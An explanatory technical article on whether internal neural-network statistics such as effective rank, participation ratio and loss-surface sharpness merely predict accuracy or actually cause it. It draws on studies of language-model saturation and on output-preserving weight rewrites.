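# Internal training metrics as diagnostics rather than causes: when a statistic predicts accuracy but does not drive it

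## What internal statistics are, and how predicting differs from causing

An internal statistic is a number computed from a neural network's weights, activations or gradients, without using its score on any task. The weights are the adjustable numbers that training sets. The activations are the values that the network's units produce for a given input, and the gradients measure how the training error, or loss, would change if each weight changed slightly. Researchers have found many internal statistics that correlate with accuracy, including the number of directions a layer uses, the share of units that never switch on, and the flatness of the loss around the final weights.

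A statistic that reliably correlates with accuracy can serve as a health check. People are also tempted to design training methods that push the statistic in the right direction, but this requires the statistic to affect accuracy, not just correlate with it. A statistic is a diagnostic if its value carries information about performance, for whatever reason. It is a causal lever if changing it while holding the other causes fixed changes performance. Some statistics are both, but evidence that a statistic is diagnostic is much easier to collect and is often mistaken for evidence that it is causal.

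Many of these statistics describe representations. Each layer of a network turns an input into a vector of activations, which is the layer's representation of that input. In *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Yadav (2026) describes an image classifier as two functions applied in sequence. The first maps an image to its representation, and the second, the classifier head, predicts a label from that representation. Yadav ran 2,000 images through the first function. Stacking the resulting vectors gives a matrix with one row per image and one column per unit.

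Engineers log such statistics throughout large training runs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection Team, 2026) describes tracking activation statistics, the size of the gradients and parameters in each layer, and how evenly the model spread work across its specialised sub-networks. On about 6,000 processors, the usual way of gathering these numbers took around 15 seconds per training step, so the team built its own system, cut the time to about one second, and logged every 10 steps instead of every 100. For reinforcement-learning runs, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a set of internal measurements used about 9% of the experiment budget.

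The readers of these logs are mostly people. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), on further training of the DeepSeek-V4 models, describes its dashboard as an aid to human developers and explicitly not a controller. A developer who sees an odd reading can look for the fault, but an automatic rule that forces the reading back to normal helps only if the statistic itself affects accuracy.

### Counting the directions a layer uses

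Two common statistics both count directions. Any matrix of representations can be split into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the data extend along it. A layer with 1,000 units could use 1,000 directions, but in practice a few are strong and the rest are weak. The ordinary rank of the matrix is therefore not very informative, because it counts every direction with a non-zero singular value equally, even one that contains only rounding error.

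Effective rank softens the count. Divide each singular value by the sum of them all, so that the results p₁, p₂, … add to 1, and compute

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

The sum with its minus sign is the entropy of the p's, which measures how evenly they are spread. The exponential of the entropy is the number of equally weighted directions that would have the same entropy. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) popularized this quantity as a way to judge image representations without labels.

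The participation ratio starts from the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix, which measure the variance along each direction. If the data have mean zero, these eigenvalues are proportional to the squares of the singular values. Then

participation ratio = (Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ².

*Differential Functionalism* (2026) interprets the participation ratio in terms of random draws. If two directions are drawn at random, each with probability equal to its share of the variance, the participation ratio is one divided by the chance that both draws give the same direction. With n equal eigenvalues, the ratio is exactly n. If one of them shrinks a little, the ratio falls to between n − 1 and n, as *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) points out.

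Suppose a layer has singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 13, gives p's of 0.769, 0.077, 0.077 and 0.077. Their entropy is 0.794, so the effective rank is about 2.2. The participation ratio uses the squared singular values, which are 100, 1, 1 and 1. The square of their sum is 10,609 and the sum of their squares is 10,003, so the ratio is about 1.06. If all four singular values are equal, both statistics equal 4.

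So one layer uses either two directions or barely more than one, depending on the formula. The squaring accounts for most of the gap, since the three weak directions hold 23% of the sum of singular values but only 3% of the variance. The rest comes from entropy, which gives more weight to small entries. For that reason, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) warns that the two counts can diverge when the spectrum has a heavy tail. With one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1, for example, the effective rank is about 89 and the participation ratio about 4. The participation ratio can equal the effective rank but never exceed it, because the squaring and the lighter weight on small entries both lower it.

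The names are a mess. *Differential Functionalism* uses "effective rank" for the participation ratio, and Clark, Marschall and colleagues (2024), in *Connectivity Structure and Dynamics of Nonlinear Recurrent Neural Networks*, use it for a quantity that they build from one. Yadav calls the participation ratio "effective dimension", a name that *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) gives to the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy. Other papers define effective rank with a cut-off. Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL*, count how many of the largest singular values it takes to reach 99% of their sum. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) counts how many it takes to reach 99% of the "spectral energy", which normally means the sum of their squares. Applied to the same four numbers,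 the definitions give five different answers:

| What the formula does | Name in use | 10, 1, 1, 1 | Four equal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential of the entropy of the singular values | Effective rank (Garrido and colleagues) | 2.21 | 4 |
| Exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues | Effective dimension (*Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning*) | 1.18 | 4 |
| Squared sum of eigenvalues over sum of squares | Effective dimension (Yadav) | 1.06 | 4 |
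| Singular values needed for 99% of their sum | Effective rank (Gulcehre and colleagues) | 4 | 4 |
| Singular values needed for 99% of the energy | Effective rank (*How Large Language Models Get Stuck*) | 3 | 4 |

Real networks produce gaps just as wide. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) measured a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model whose representations have 1,024 dimensions. One direction held 99.5% of the variance. The entropy count was about 120 on the singular values and 1.06 on the eigenvalues, even though the model was healthy. An alarm triggered by a drop in the eigenvalue count would never go off, because that count is already about as low as it can go. From here on, "effective rank" means the entropy count on the singular values unless otherwise defined.

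### Four questions about one correlation

Suppose a statistic goes up with accuracy over some collection of trained networks. People then ask whether it "matters", and that word covers four different questions:

- Does the statistic predict accuracy?
- Does changing the statistic change accuracy?
- Is a good value necessary for good accuracy?
- Is a good value sufficient for good accuracy?

Testing whether a statistic predicts accuracy requires only observation. Yadav computed the participation ratio of the final representation for 52 ready-made image classifiers and found a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, rising to 0.67 after an adjustment for model size. Such a result applies to the particular networks and tasks tested, though. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026) tried several statistics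 on six datasets, and in one group of models only intrinsic dimension (another way of counting directions) predicted accuracy on all six, with a negative correlation. Because the two kinds of dimension correlated with accuracy in opposite directions, in different sets of models, a reader who carries the sign over from one paper to the next can get the diagnosis backwards.

Whether changing the statistic changes accuracy is a question about intervention, which means deliberately changing a quantity rather than watching it vary. Intervening and observing can lead to different conclusions, so Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*, accept a correlation as useful for diagnosis but ask for a causal relation before anyone acts on it. Intervening on effective rank is awkward because it can't be changed directly. Researchers have to change the weights,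 the data or the training loss, and each of those changes affects other things too.

Gulcehre and colleagues studied agents that learn Atari games from a fixed log of earlier play. They could not set the rank directly, so they sorted finished runs into those above and below a threshold and compared the scores. In the game Gravitar, with the threshold at the median, the high-rank runs scored 1.15 higher on a normalised scale when the network used ReLU units (which output zero for any negative input), but only 0.19 higher when it used smooth tanh units. They call the sorting an emulated intervention and warn that the difference need not be causal. Whatever made the runs differ in rank may also have affected their scores.

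A high rank is necessary for good accuracy if no low-rank network is accurate, and sufficient if every high-rank network is. Garrido and colleagues studied 110 models from five methods of learning from unlabelled images and concluded that, within one method, a high rank is necessary for good performance. They did not find it sufficient, since on a dataset of car photographs the best run of one method did not have the highest rank. For Atari agents, a high rank is not even necessary, at least under the cut-off definition. Gulcehre and colleagues found some settings where rank had collapsed but scores were as good as the best in their narrower search, and others where rank was high but scores were poor. For language models, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, judge low effective rank neither necessary nor sufficient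 for the late decline of small models.

A statistic can be necessary for high accuracy even when increasing it doesn't help. If a network needs at least 50 directions to separate its classes and already has 300, raising the count to 400 does not improve accuracy. Increasing a statistic can also improve accuracy without being necessary or sufficient for it, when it is one of several things that help.

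### What can lie behind the correlation

Four causal patterns can produce the same upward-sloping cloud of points.

The statistic may cause accuracy, and there is a respectable argument that rank does. Garrido and colleagues start from Cover's theorem, by which a linear classifier can fit its training data better when its inputs have higher rank. In the extreme case where all the representations lie on one line, a linear classifier can only divide that line into intervals, one for each class.

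Accuracy, or learning progress more generally, may instead drive the statistic. In the Atari runs, the rank dropped to a very low value within a handful of updates without hurting the score, then rose later as the agents learned more complex behaviour. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest that a network that has learned only simple behaviour does not need many directions. On that reading, rank reflects how far learning has progressed, and artificially raising it would not help the agent learn.

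A third factor, called a confounder, may affect both the statistic and accuracy. Common candidates are training settings, such as the batch size (the number of examples used for each update), and events inside the network. Late in some Atari runs, the rank and the score collapsed together, and Gulcehre and colleagues attribute both collapses to dead units, which are ReLU units that output zero whatever the input.

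In the remaining pattern, a training setting changes the statistic, and the statistic changes accuracy. Adjusting the statistic can therefore change accuracy, and the statistic also explains why the recipe works. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) discusses this case alongside the common cause because the two are so hard to tell apart from outside. In both, the statistic and performance change together when someone changes a training setting. They differ in whether performance would still have changed if the statistic had been held fixed.

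### An invented example

A small model shows how strong a correlation can be with no lever behind it. The model and its numbers are made up. Let H be a training setting that varies from run to run with variance 1. The statistic S and the accuracy A, in arbitrary units, both depend on H:

S = H + e
A = 2H + u

Here e and u are independent random disturbances, each with variance 0.25. The variance of S is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, the variance of A is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25, and their covariance is 2. The correlation is therefore strong, at 2/√(1.25 × 4.25), or about 0.87. A run whose S is one unit higher has, on average, an A that is 1.6 units higher.

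Setting S by hand replaces the first equation with S = a chosen value and leaves the second unchanged. S does not appear in the second equation, so A does not change.

We cannot learn this from a log of S and A alone. Suppose instead that S = H + e as before but A = 1.6S + v, where v is a disturbance with variance 1.05. The variances and covariance of S and A are the same in both cases, and if all the variables are normally distributed, so is the full joint distribution of S and A. Yet in the second case, raising S by one unit raises A by 1.6. Logging S and A for more runs would not distinguish the two cases. Recording H would, because among runs with the same H, the correlation between S and A is zero in the first case and about 0.62 in the second.

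S is still a good diagnostic in the first world. It accounts for 75% of the variance in accuracy. Again assuming normal distributions, the run with the higher S also has the higher accuracy in about 83% of pairs. S can also be measured without labelled examples. S can predict accuracy without affecting it because S is correlated with H, which does affect accuracy.

The relation between S and A holds only while H is the main cause of variation in both. If someone adds a term to the training loss that raises S by 2 and has no other effect, the old relation predicts that accuracy will rise by 3.2, but accuracy does not change. If mislabelled training data lower A by 3 without affecting H, S does not reflect the drop. The disturbances e and u also change S and A independently of H, but this is harmless as long as H varies widely. If everyone settles on nearly the same setting, so that the variance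 of H falls to 0.1, the correlation drops to about 0.42, even though the equations are the same.

Wang observed a failure of this kind in a real model. He trained Qwen3-0.6B further in several ways, one of which cycled through the same eight examples. After 1,000 steps, the loss on text outside the training set was 4.43, compared with 2.53 for a normal run. Effective rank rose from about 813 to 878, and it rose in all three repetitions, although it is usually expected to fall when a representation decays. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest rank would therefore have selected the most damaged one.

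## When training settings move both: effective rank in language models

The last step of a language model is a matrix multiplication. The earlier layers turn the text so far into a vector of d numbers, and the unembedding matrix, also called the language-modelling head, turns that vector into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the higher the predicted probability that it comes next. The matrix has one row per token, usually tens of thousands, and d columns, so its rank cannot exceed d. Its effective rank depends only on its weights, whereas the effective rank of a representation also depends on the inputs.

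Several researchers have blamed a low effective rank in this matrix for a decline in small models' performance. The evidence came from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found that Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters got worse at predicting text late in training, a pattern called saturation. On average, the final checkpoints fell 8% short of the trend fitted to the larger models. The 160-million-parameter model answered 79.6% of a set of science questions correctly at its best checkpoint and 73.4% at its last.

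In the small models, the singular values of the unembedding matrix grew steadily more equal until they were nearly uniform, and then one abruptly became much larger than the rest. So effective rank climbed for most of the run and collapsed around when the loss began to rise. The larger models showed no such collapse.

### The case for a causal reading

The softmax bottleneck provided a mechanism for the correlation. A model's scores for many contexts form a matrix with one row per context. This matrix is the product of a matrix with d columns and one with d rows, so its rank is at most d. If the true next-token log probabilities vary along more than d directions, no choice of weights can reproduce them exactly. To estimate how many directions real text needs, Godey and colleagues counted which tokens follow each four-token context in several collections of text. An approximation with 1,000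 to 2,000 directions still left about half the error, and the error became negligible only with 10,000 to 15,000 directions.

They also intervened on rank by replacing the head of each trained model with a product of two thinner matrices, which caps the head's rank at a chosen number r. They trained the new heads on about 150 million tokens, with the rest of each model frozen, and found that predictions got noticeably worse once r fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model.

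This is good evidence that a narrow head hurts performance. It is weaker evidence about saturation, because the cap limits the number of directions available, and a small Pythia model has the same d before and after its decline. The experiment did not vary how evenly the model uses those directions, which is what changes late in training. Only Pythia offered enough checkpoints at these sizes, and Godey and colleagues did not claim that every small model must saturate. In *Tending Towards Stability*, Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024) reported a related pattern in other Pythia weight matrices, where layers with a higher effective rank settled into their final behaviour sooner. They called the relationship "purely correlational".

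In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) later capped the head's rank during training. They trained eight models of about two billion parameters, with identical bodies but heads capped at different ranks, from 32 to 4,096. The model with the highest cap needed 700 million tokens to match the loss that the model with the lowest cap reached after 11 billion. The researchers attribute the gap to the head's effect on learning. The error signal has to pass back through the head to reach the other layers, and in existing models 95–99% of its magnitude is lost there.

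However, capping the head's rank also changes which scores the model can produce. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated the two effects in a model of 2.26 million parameters. Halving only the rank of the gradient returning through the head raised the loss by 0.059, while halving the rank of the head raised it by 0.180. The model is tiny and each condition had only five runs, but at that scale most of the increase from halving the head's rank came from something other than the blocked gradient. Both experiments remove directions entirely, so neither measures what happens when a head of fixed width uses its directions less evenly.

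### What each training setting does

Kulkarni and colleagues asked whether the correlation holds outside Pythia and what makes the rank low. They trained 108 models in the style of OLMo, an open family of language models, on the Pile, the text collection that Pythia used. The models had widths d from 64 to 768 and 4 to 75 million parameters, not counting the matrices that convert tokens to and from vectors. Each was trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens.

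The baseline recipe used 8 billion tokens and batches of 32 text sequences. The team then varied one setting at a time, with one exception. The settings included weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each update; the learning rate, which controls how large the updates are; and how far the learning rate falls during training. The team lists 18 variants for each of the six model sizes, but the baseline appears in all five groups of settings, so there are 14 distinct recipes per size.

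| Setting | Values | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 32 to 512 sequences | Rises steadily | Falls, then rises |
| Weight decay | 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 | Rises | Depends on model size |
| Learning rate | Multiples of ten around a recommended value | Barely changes | Changes a lot |
| Final learning rate | 0, 1% or 10% of the peak | Highest at 10% | Worst at 10% |
| Training tokens | 8 to 128 billion, with larger batches | Rises | Falls |

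Batch size had the clearest effect on rank, especially in the smaller models. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that in small batches the common tokens dominate the gradients and push many rows of the matrix in similar directions, while rare tokens appear too rarely to counteract them. Larger batches average this out. Loss, however, was lowest at intermediate batch sizes, so rank and performance would improve together in a test of only small batches but move in opposite directions in a test of only large ones. All these runs used the same amount of text, so a batch size of 512 allowed one-sixteenth as many updates as a batch size of 32. The team also did not retune the learning rate for each batch size, which they suspect explains the slightly higher loss at the largest sizes.

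Stronger weight decay consistently kept the effective rank high. But the models with 4 and 8 million parameters predicted text best with weak decay, so at those sizes the better model had the lower rank. Larger models did better with somewhat more decay.

Even the direction of weight decay's effect on rank depends on which matrix is measured. The theory in *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) predicts that smaller batches and stronger weight decay both lower the rank of a network's weight matrices. In the unembedding results, smaller batches did lower the rank, but stronger weight decay raised it. Han, Bordt and colleagues found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) that strong weight decay roughly halved the rank of one of the main matrices in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. It also reduced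 overfitting and made information in the representations easier for a linear classifier to read. In a heavily trained model with a billion parameters, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 slightly increased the loss, from 2.609 to 2.621, but the model did better after further training on specific tasks.

Weight decay can affect performance in many ways, so a change in loss after a change in weight decay is weak evidence about the unembedding matrix. Lower rank elsewhere in a model also doesn't always hurt performance much. In *Spectral Weight Decay*, Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026) directly targeted the weight matrices between the embeddings and the head. They more than halved the average effective rank, while loss increased by 1.1%.

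Changing the learning rate can affect loss and effective rank differently. Multiplying or dividing it by ten changed the loss substantially but barely changed the rank. Lowering it to only 10% of its peak by the end of training preserved more rank than lowering it to 1% or zero, but gave the worst loss, probably because the updates were still too large for the weights to settle.

Training on more tokens was the only change that improved both throughout. It was also the only change not made in isolation, because the batch size grew from 32 to 512 along with the number of tokens. Larger batches raise the rank by themselves, so these runs can't show how much of the increase came from the extra text.

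### How much of the correlation remains

Across all 108 models, the rank correlation between effective rank and loss was −0.70. Adjusting for the training settings shrank it to −0.13 in one of the paper's tables and −0.26 in another. Adding effective rank to a formula that already included model size, computation and number of tokens did not improve its predictions for models left out of the fit. The invented example with a shared cause H behaves the same way.

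The results are less consistent within each model size. The adjusted correlation was about zero for the 4-million-parameter models and a statistically significant −0.48 for the 75-million-parameter ones. Kulkarni and colleagues think that the small models were more often trained with batches too large for them, which keeps the rank high while the loss gets worse. These correlations are uncertain because there were only 18 models per size and four or five settings to adjust for. Still, the correlation was strongest at the largest size tested, so the study gives no reason to assume that it disappears in bigger models.

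Which rank is measured also matters. In the same 108 models, the effective rank of the final representations correlated with loss at +0.77, so models with a higher rank tended to be worse. That correlation also nearly vanished after adjustment. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* describes representation rank falling, rising and falling again within a single run, in both OLMo and Pythia models.

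### A collapse without a decline

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the saturation explanation by comparing three small models. Pythia-14M got worse near the end of training as the effective rank of its unembedding matrix dropped sharply. They trained an OLMo model with the same configuration, except that it ran the two parts of each layer in sequence rather than in parallel. Its loss did not rise, and its rank did not collapse. A third model, an OLMo-14M trained on 8 billion tokens with a batch size of 32, ended with a much lower rank, but its loss did not rise either.

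The third model is a counterexample to the claim that a low rank is enough to cause saturation. It saw only 8 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia models, but because its batches were small, it still had roughly 122,000 updates (assuming sequences of 2,048 tokens, as in the main suite), not far from Pythia's 143,000. The more serious difference is that its rank fell gradually while Pythia's fell suddenly. Kulkarni and colleagues point this out and suggest that the speed of the fall may matter. They also noticed that Pythia-14M's largest singular value was much higher than in their own models, and suspect that its parallel layers contributed to the problem. In that case, the falling rank and the rising loss could both be symptoms of an instability.

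The three runs do not support the team's other conclusion, that saturation can happen without a low rank. Evidence for it would be a model whose performance declines late in training while its rank stays high, and none of the three runs produced one.

### Quantisation, fine-tuning and forgetting

Rank was most clearly connected with performance after quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Among the 4-million-parameter models, a lower rank almost always went with a higher loss after quantisation. Some models trained with weak weight decay predicted text well before quantisation despite a very low rank, but quantisation damaged them badly. The 28-million-parameter models showed a similar pattern with a few outliers, and the 75-million-parameter models were inconsistent. Across all sizes, a correlation of about −0.21 remained after adjustment for training settings.

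So a collapsed unembedding matrix is a reasonable warning sign for anyone planning to quantise a very small model, but the collapse may not cause the damage. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, followed models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that quantisation error jumped when the learning rate fell, largely regardless of the amount of training data. They also cite earlier work in which weight decay controlled extreme activation values, which make quantisation harder. Weak weight decay could therefore have produced both the low rank and the fragility in the smallest OLMo models. The adjustment includes weight decay, but a standard adjustment assumes that weight decay matters equally at every model size, and here the damage was concentrated in the smallest models.

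Effective rank was much less useful for predicting the results of fine-tuning, which continues training on a narrower set of data. The team fine-tuned the models on Python code and on mathematical web pages. Effective rank before fine-tuning had correlations of −0.63 and −0.64 with the loss afterwards, but these shrank to 0.04 and 0.01 when the team controlled for model size and token count.

Forgetting followed the same pattern. After fine-tuning on code, loss on the original kind of text had a correlation of −0.59 with effective rank before fine-tuning, but 0.02 after controlling for model size and token count. The models trained with weak weight decay had the most collapsed matrices, yet they tended to do best on the original kind of text after fine-tuning.

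### What varying the settings can establish

Each group of runs is an experiment on a training setting. Changing the batch size or the weight decay changed both rank and loss, so each setting is a cause of both. This is firm evidence of confounding, at least in models this small. Changing the learning rate changed the loss a lot while the rank stayed the same, so effective rank can't be the main thing determining performance.

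Rank could still have a modest effect on loss. Every change in rank came with a change in training settings, which can lower the loss in one way and raise it in another. Suppose, hypothetically, that ending training at a higher learning rate lowers the loss by 0.02 by preserving rank but raises it by 0.10 because the weights never settle. Rank and loss would then rise together, even though the extra rank helped.

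Statistical adjustment doesn't solve this problem. If batch size affects loss partly through rank, adjusting for batch size removes much of the variation in rank needed to detect rank's effect on loss. The remaining variation has to come from runs with the same training settings but different ranks, and the published list of settings includes no deliberate repeats with different random seeds. The abstract states that low effective rank "does not cause" the late decline. The limitations section more accurately calls the results "observational rather than fully causal" and recommends experiments that manipulate rank while holding other factors constant.

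Kulkarni and colleagues recommend comparing geometry only between models trained under matched settings, and always alongside tests of performance. They advise against stopping a run just because its rank is falling, since some of their best models had fairly low rank. The matched settings have to include the architecture. Some models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. In the 4-million-parameter model, this choice raised the effective rank from 49% of its maximum to 56%, while the loss worsened from 6.68 to 6.78. In the 75-million-parameter model, it raised the rank from 85% to 88%, and the loss improved from 4.62 to 4.59.

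## Changing a statistic while the network's outputs stay the same

Comparing training recipes means training many networks. Another test takes much less compute because it uses a single network that is already trained. The test is to rewrite that network's weights so that the statistic changes but every output stays the same. If this is possible, the statistic's value cannot by itself determine accuracy.

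### Stretching a representation

Let h be the representation that a layer produces, and let W be the matrix of weights that the next layer applies to it. Choose any invertible matrix A, meaning a matrix whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Replace h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹. The next layer then computes

(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh,

which is what it computed before, so every prediction stays the same.

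Suppose the representation has two units that vary independently, each with variance 1. Its participation ratio is (1 + 1)² / (1² + 1²) = 2. Stretching the first axis tenfold raises that unit's variance to 100, and the ratio falls to (100 + 1)² / (100² + 1²), or about 1.02, as if the layer had collapsed from two directions to one. Effective rank falls less, from 2 to about 1.36. If the classifier's score was three times the first unit plus twice the second, dividing the first weight by ten offsets the stretch and leaves every score unchanged. For example, an input with representation (1, 1) scored 5 before the stretch. Its representation is now (10, 1), the weights are 0.3 and 2, and the score is still 5.

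A rewrite can also raise the participation ratio. Whitening raises it to its maximum by rescaling the directions until all have the same variance. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, whitened a layer of a small digit classifier. The variances along the layer's directions ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6 before whitening and were all about 1 afterwards. An invertible matrix can't change the number of directions with non-zero variance, so the ordinary rank stays fixed. But if that number is r, a rewrite can set the participation ratio to any value above 1, up to r.

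Cain borrows the physicists' term "gauge freedom" to describe how the same network function has many equally valid coordinate systems. Geometric measurements depend on which one the network uses. In a small classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs, Cain applied a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, then adjusted the next weights to compensate. All the predictions stayed the same, but the nearest neighbour, judged by the angle between representations, changed for about 37% of the images. Cain recommends either using quantities that these coordinate changes don't affect or stating which coordinates a measurement assumes.

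These experiments changed one layer of small models. In larger networks, normalisation and skip connections limit which rewrites are possible. A ReLU layer can absorb only some rewrites into its own weights, such as multiplying a unit by a positive number. Any other A needs an extra matrix after the layer.

### Which statistics the outputs determine

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives a general rule for which properties of a representation can be determined from a network's outputs. It splits a network into a map from inputs to representations and a head that turns representations into outputs. Many such pairs produce identical outputs, and a fibre is the set of all pairs that share one input–output function. The outputs determine a property exactly when it has the same value throughout each fibre. If two pairs in one fibre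 have different values, no function of the outputs alone could return both.

One counterexample is therefore enough to show that the outputs do not determine a statistic. Counterexamples are easy to build by appending extra numbers to the representation and giving them zero weight in the head. Sevetlidis did this with OfficeHome, a collection of object pictures in four visual styles, or domains. Appending a four-number code for the domain raised the dimension of the representation from 512 to 516 and its average effective rank from 73.6 to 74.0. The accuracy of a probe trained to read the domain from the representation rose from 66.7% to 100%. The object classifier gave the new numbers zero weight, so its accuracy stayed at 75.6%.

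The rise in rank is much smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 3.2. Other additions had much larger effects. On CIFAR-10, Sevetlidis also tested how well a probe could classify the transformation applied to an image, such as a flip or a rotation. The object classifier's accuracy stayed at 93.1% throughout.

| Added to the representation | Extra dimensions | Effective rank | Probe accuracy |
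|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 15.9 | 59% |
| Edge directions in the image | 16 | 17.6 | 60% |
| Colour counts from the image | 48 | 21.4 | 62% |
| Learned code for the transformation | 128 | 20.1 | 79% |
| Random numbers | 128 | 38.7 | 59% |

Random numbers more than doubled the effective rank without making the transformation any easier to read. The learned code made the transformation far easier to read but raised the rank by only about four. So a higher rank doesn't necessarily mean a representation holds more useful information.

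Sevetlidis accepts the objection that an ordinary classifier sees only pixels and has no access to a domain label, and treats the label as side information. The objection doesn't apply to the colour counts, which come from the image itself.

The outputs determine any statistic computed from them, such as accuracy or whether flipping an image changes the prediction. With a linear head, they also set a minimum for the representation's ordinary rank. If a ten-class classifier's scores vary along nine directions, the representation must vary along at least nine. The outputs don't determine how evenly the representation uses its directions, so they don't fix its effective rank or participation ratio.

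Whether the statistic can change while the outputs stay the same also depends on which networks are considered. If the head always maps different representations to different outputs, a flip leaves the representation unchanged exactly when it leaves the prediction unchanged. The statistic is also a function of the outputs if training always produces the same representation for a given set of outputs.

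### Sharp minima that predict equally well

The best-known version of the argument concerns flatness. A minimum of the loss is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) recounts Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 argument that flat minima correspond to simpler models, which should overfit less. Keskar and colleagues later found that training with large batches tends to end in sharp minima.

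Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* how to change a ReLU network's sharpness without changing its predictions. Multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. Multiplying the weights into a layer of ReLU units by α and dividing the weights out of it by α therefore leaves the network's predictions the same, but changes the curvature of the loss, a common measure of sharpness.

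Even in a network with one unit, the sharpness of a minimum can change while the outputs stay the same. Suppose the network's output is b × ReLU(a × x), and it is trained on the single example x = 1 with target 1, using half the squared error as the loss. Any positive a and b with ab = 1 fit perfectly, and the largest curvature of the loss at that point is a² + b². This is 2 when a = b = 1 and 100.01 when a = 10 and b = 0.1. The second minimum is therefore about 50 times sharper than the first, although both networks give the same output for every x.

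Dinh and colleagues proved that in ReLU networks with one hidden layer, any minimum with non-zero curvature can be made arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's outputs. So if one network generalises better than another, some version of the better network with the same outputs is also the sharper of the two. Flatness can also be defined as the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays low, but this volume is infinite for every such minimum, so it can't be used to rank them. Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar flaw in a measure that tests sharpness only within a random subset of directions. They acknowledged that among the minima that standard training finds, those that generalise well tend to be flatter.

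### Networks that training reaches

Rewriting a network's weights without changing its outputs proves that, over all possible weights, a good value of the statistic is neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy. Stretching gives an accurate network a participation ratio close to 1, and whitening gives a poor network the maximum. But a diagnostic only has to work on networks that someone might train, and training may rarely produce networks this extreme.

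A rewrite also doesn't prove that the statistic has no effect, because it changes the next weights to exactly cancel the change in the representation. Stretching the representation while leaving the next weights alone would usually change the outputs.

Some theoretical work supports the idea that training narrows the choice. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied networks with two layers of weights and no non-linearity between them. Among all the weights that fit the data perfectly, the hidden representations are almost arbitrary, and the researchers were able to arrange one set of points in the shape of an elephant. Among the solutions with the smallest weights, however, the data determine how similar the representations of any two inputs are. The participation ratio and the effective rank can both be calculated from these similarities, so in this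 group they depend only on the data. Weight decay favours small weights, but Braun and colleagues did not analyse how training arrives at a solution.

Results from experiments on larger networks are mixed. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) found that networks trained from different random starting weights had similar strongest directions. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) examined an upper bound on relative flatness, a measure that accounts for the size of the weights. One kind of rewrite that leaves the network's outputs unchanged can make this bound arbitrarily large. But in five ordinary image classifiers, the bound before any rewriting was only 10–12% above the lowest value such a rewrite could give, and weight decay brought it closer to that minimum.

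On the other hand, Sevetlidis trained ten classifiers in the ordinary way to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Their accuracy averaged 87.7% with a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points, while their effective rank averaged 35.7 with a standard deviation of 18.9. Ten more networks with a narrow bottleneck averaged 88.3% accuracy and an effective rank of 1.9. Telling two classes apart takes only one direction, so the rank can vary unusually widely on this task. Still, the results show that ordinary training does not always produce a consistent effective rank.

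Networks with identical outputs can also differ in how well they tolerate changes to their weights. Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks to recognise handwritten digits, then rewrote them by rescaling units, duplicating units or adding unused ones. The rewritten networks had the same test error as the originals, but their error rose faster as the researchers added random noise to the weights. Because quantisation also disturbs the weights, a statistic that does not reliably indicate a network's current accuracy could still predict damage from quantisation, as low effective rank did in the smallest OLMo models.

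### How a rewritten network learns

Two networks with the same outputs can diverge at the next training step. If the target for the earlier one-unit network rises from 1 to 1.1, one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 closes about 2% of the gap when a = b = 1, but practically all of it when a = 10 and b = 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first network closes about 20% of the gap, while the second overshoots to an output of 2.0. Sharpness strongly affected the result of the step even though it had no effect on the predictions beforehand.

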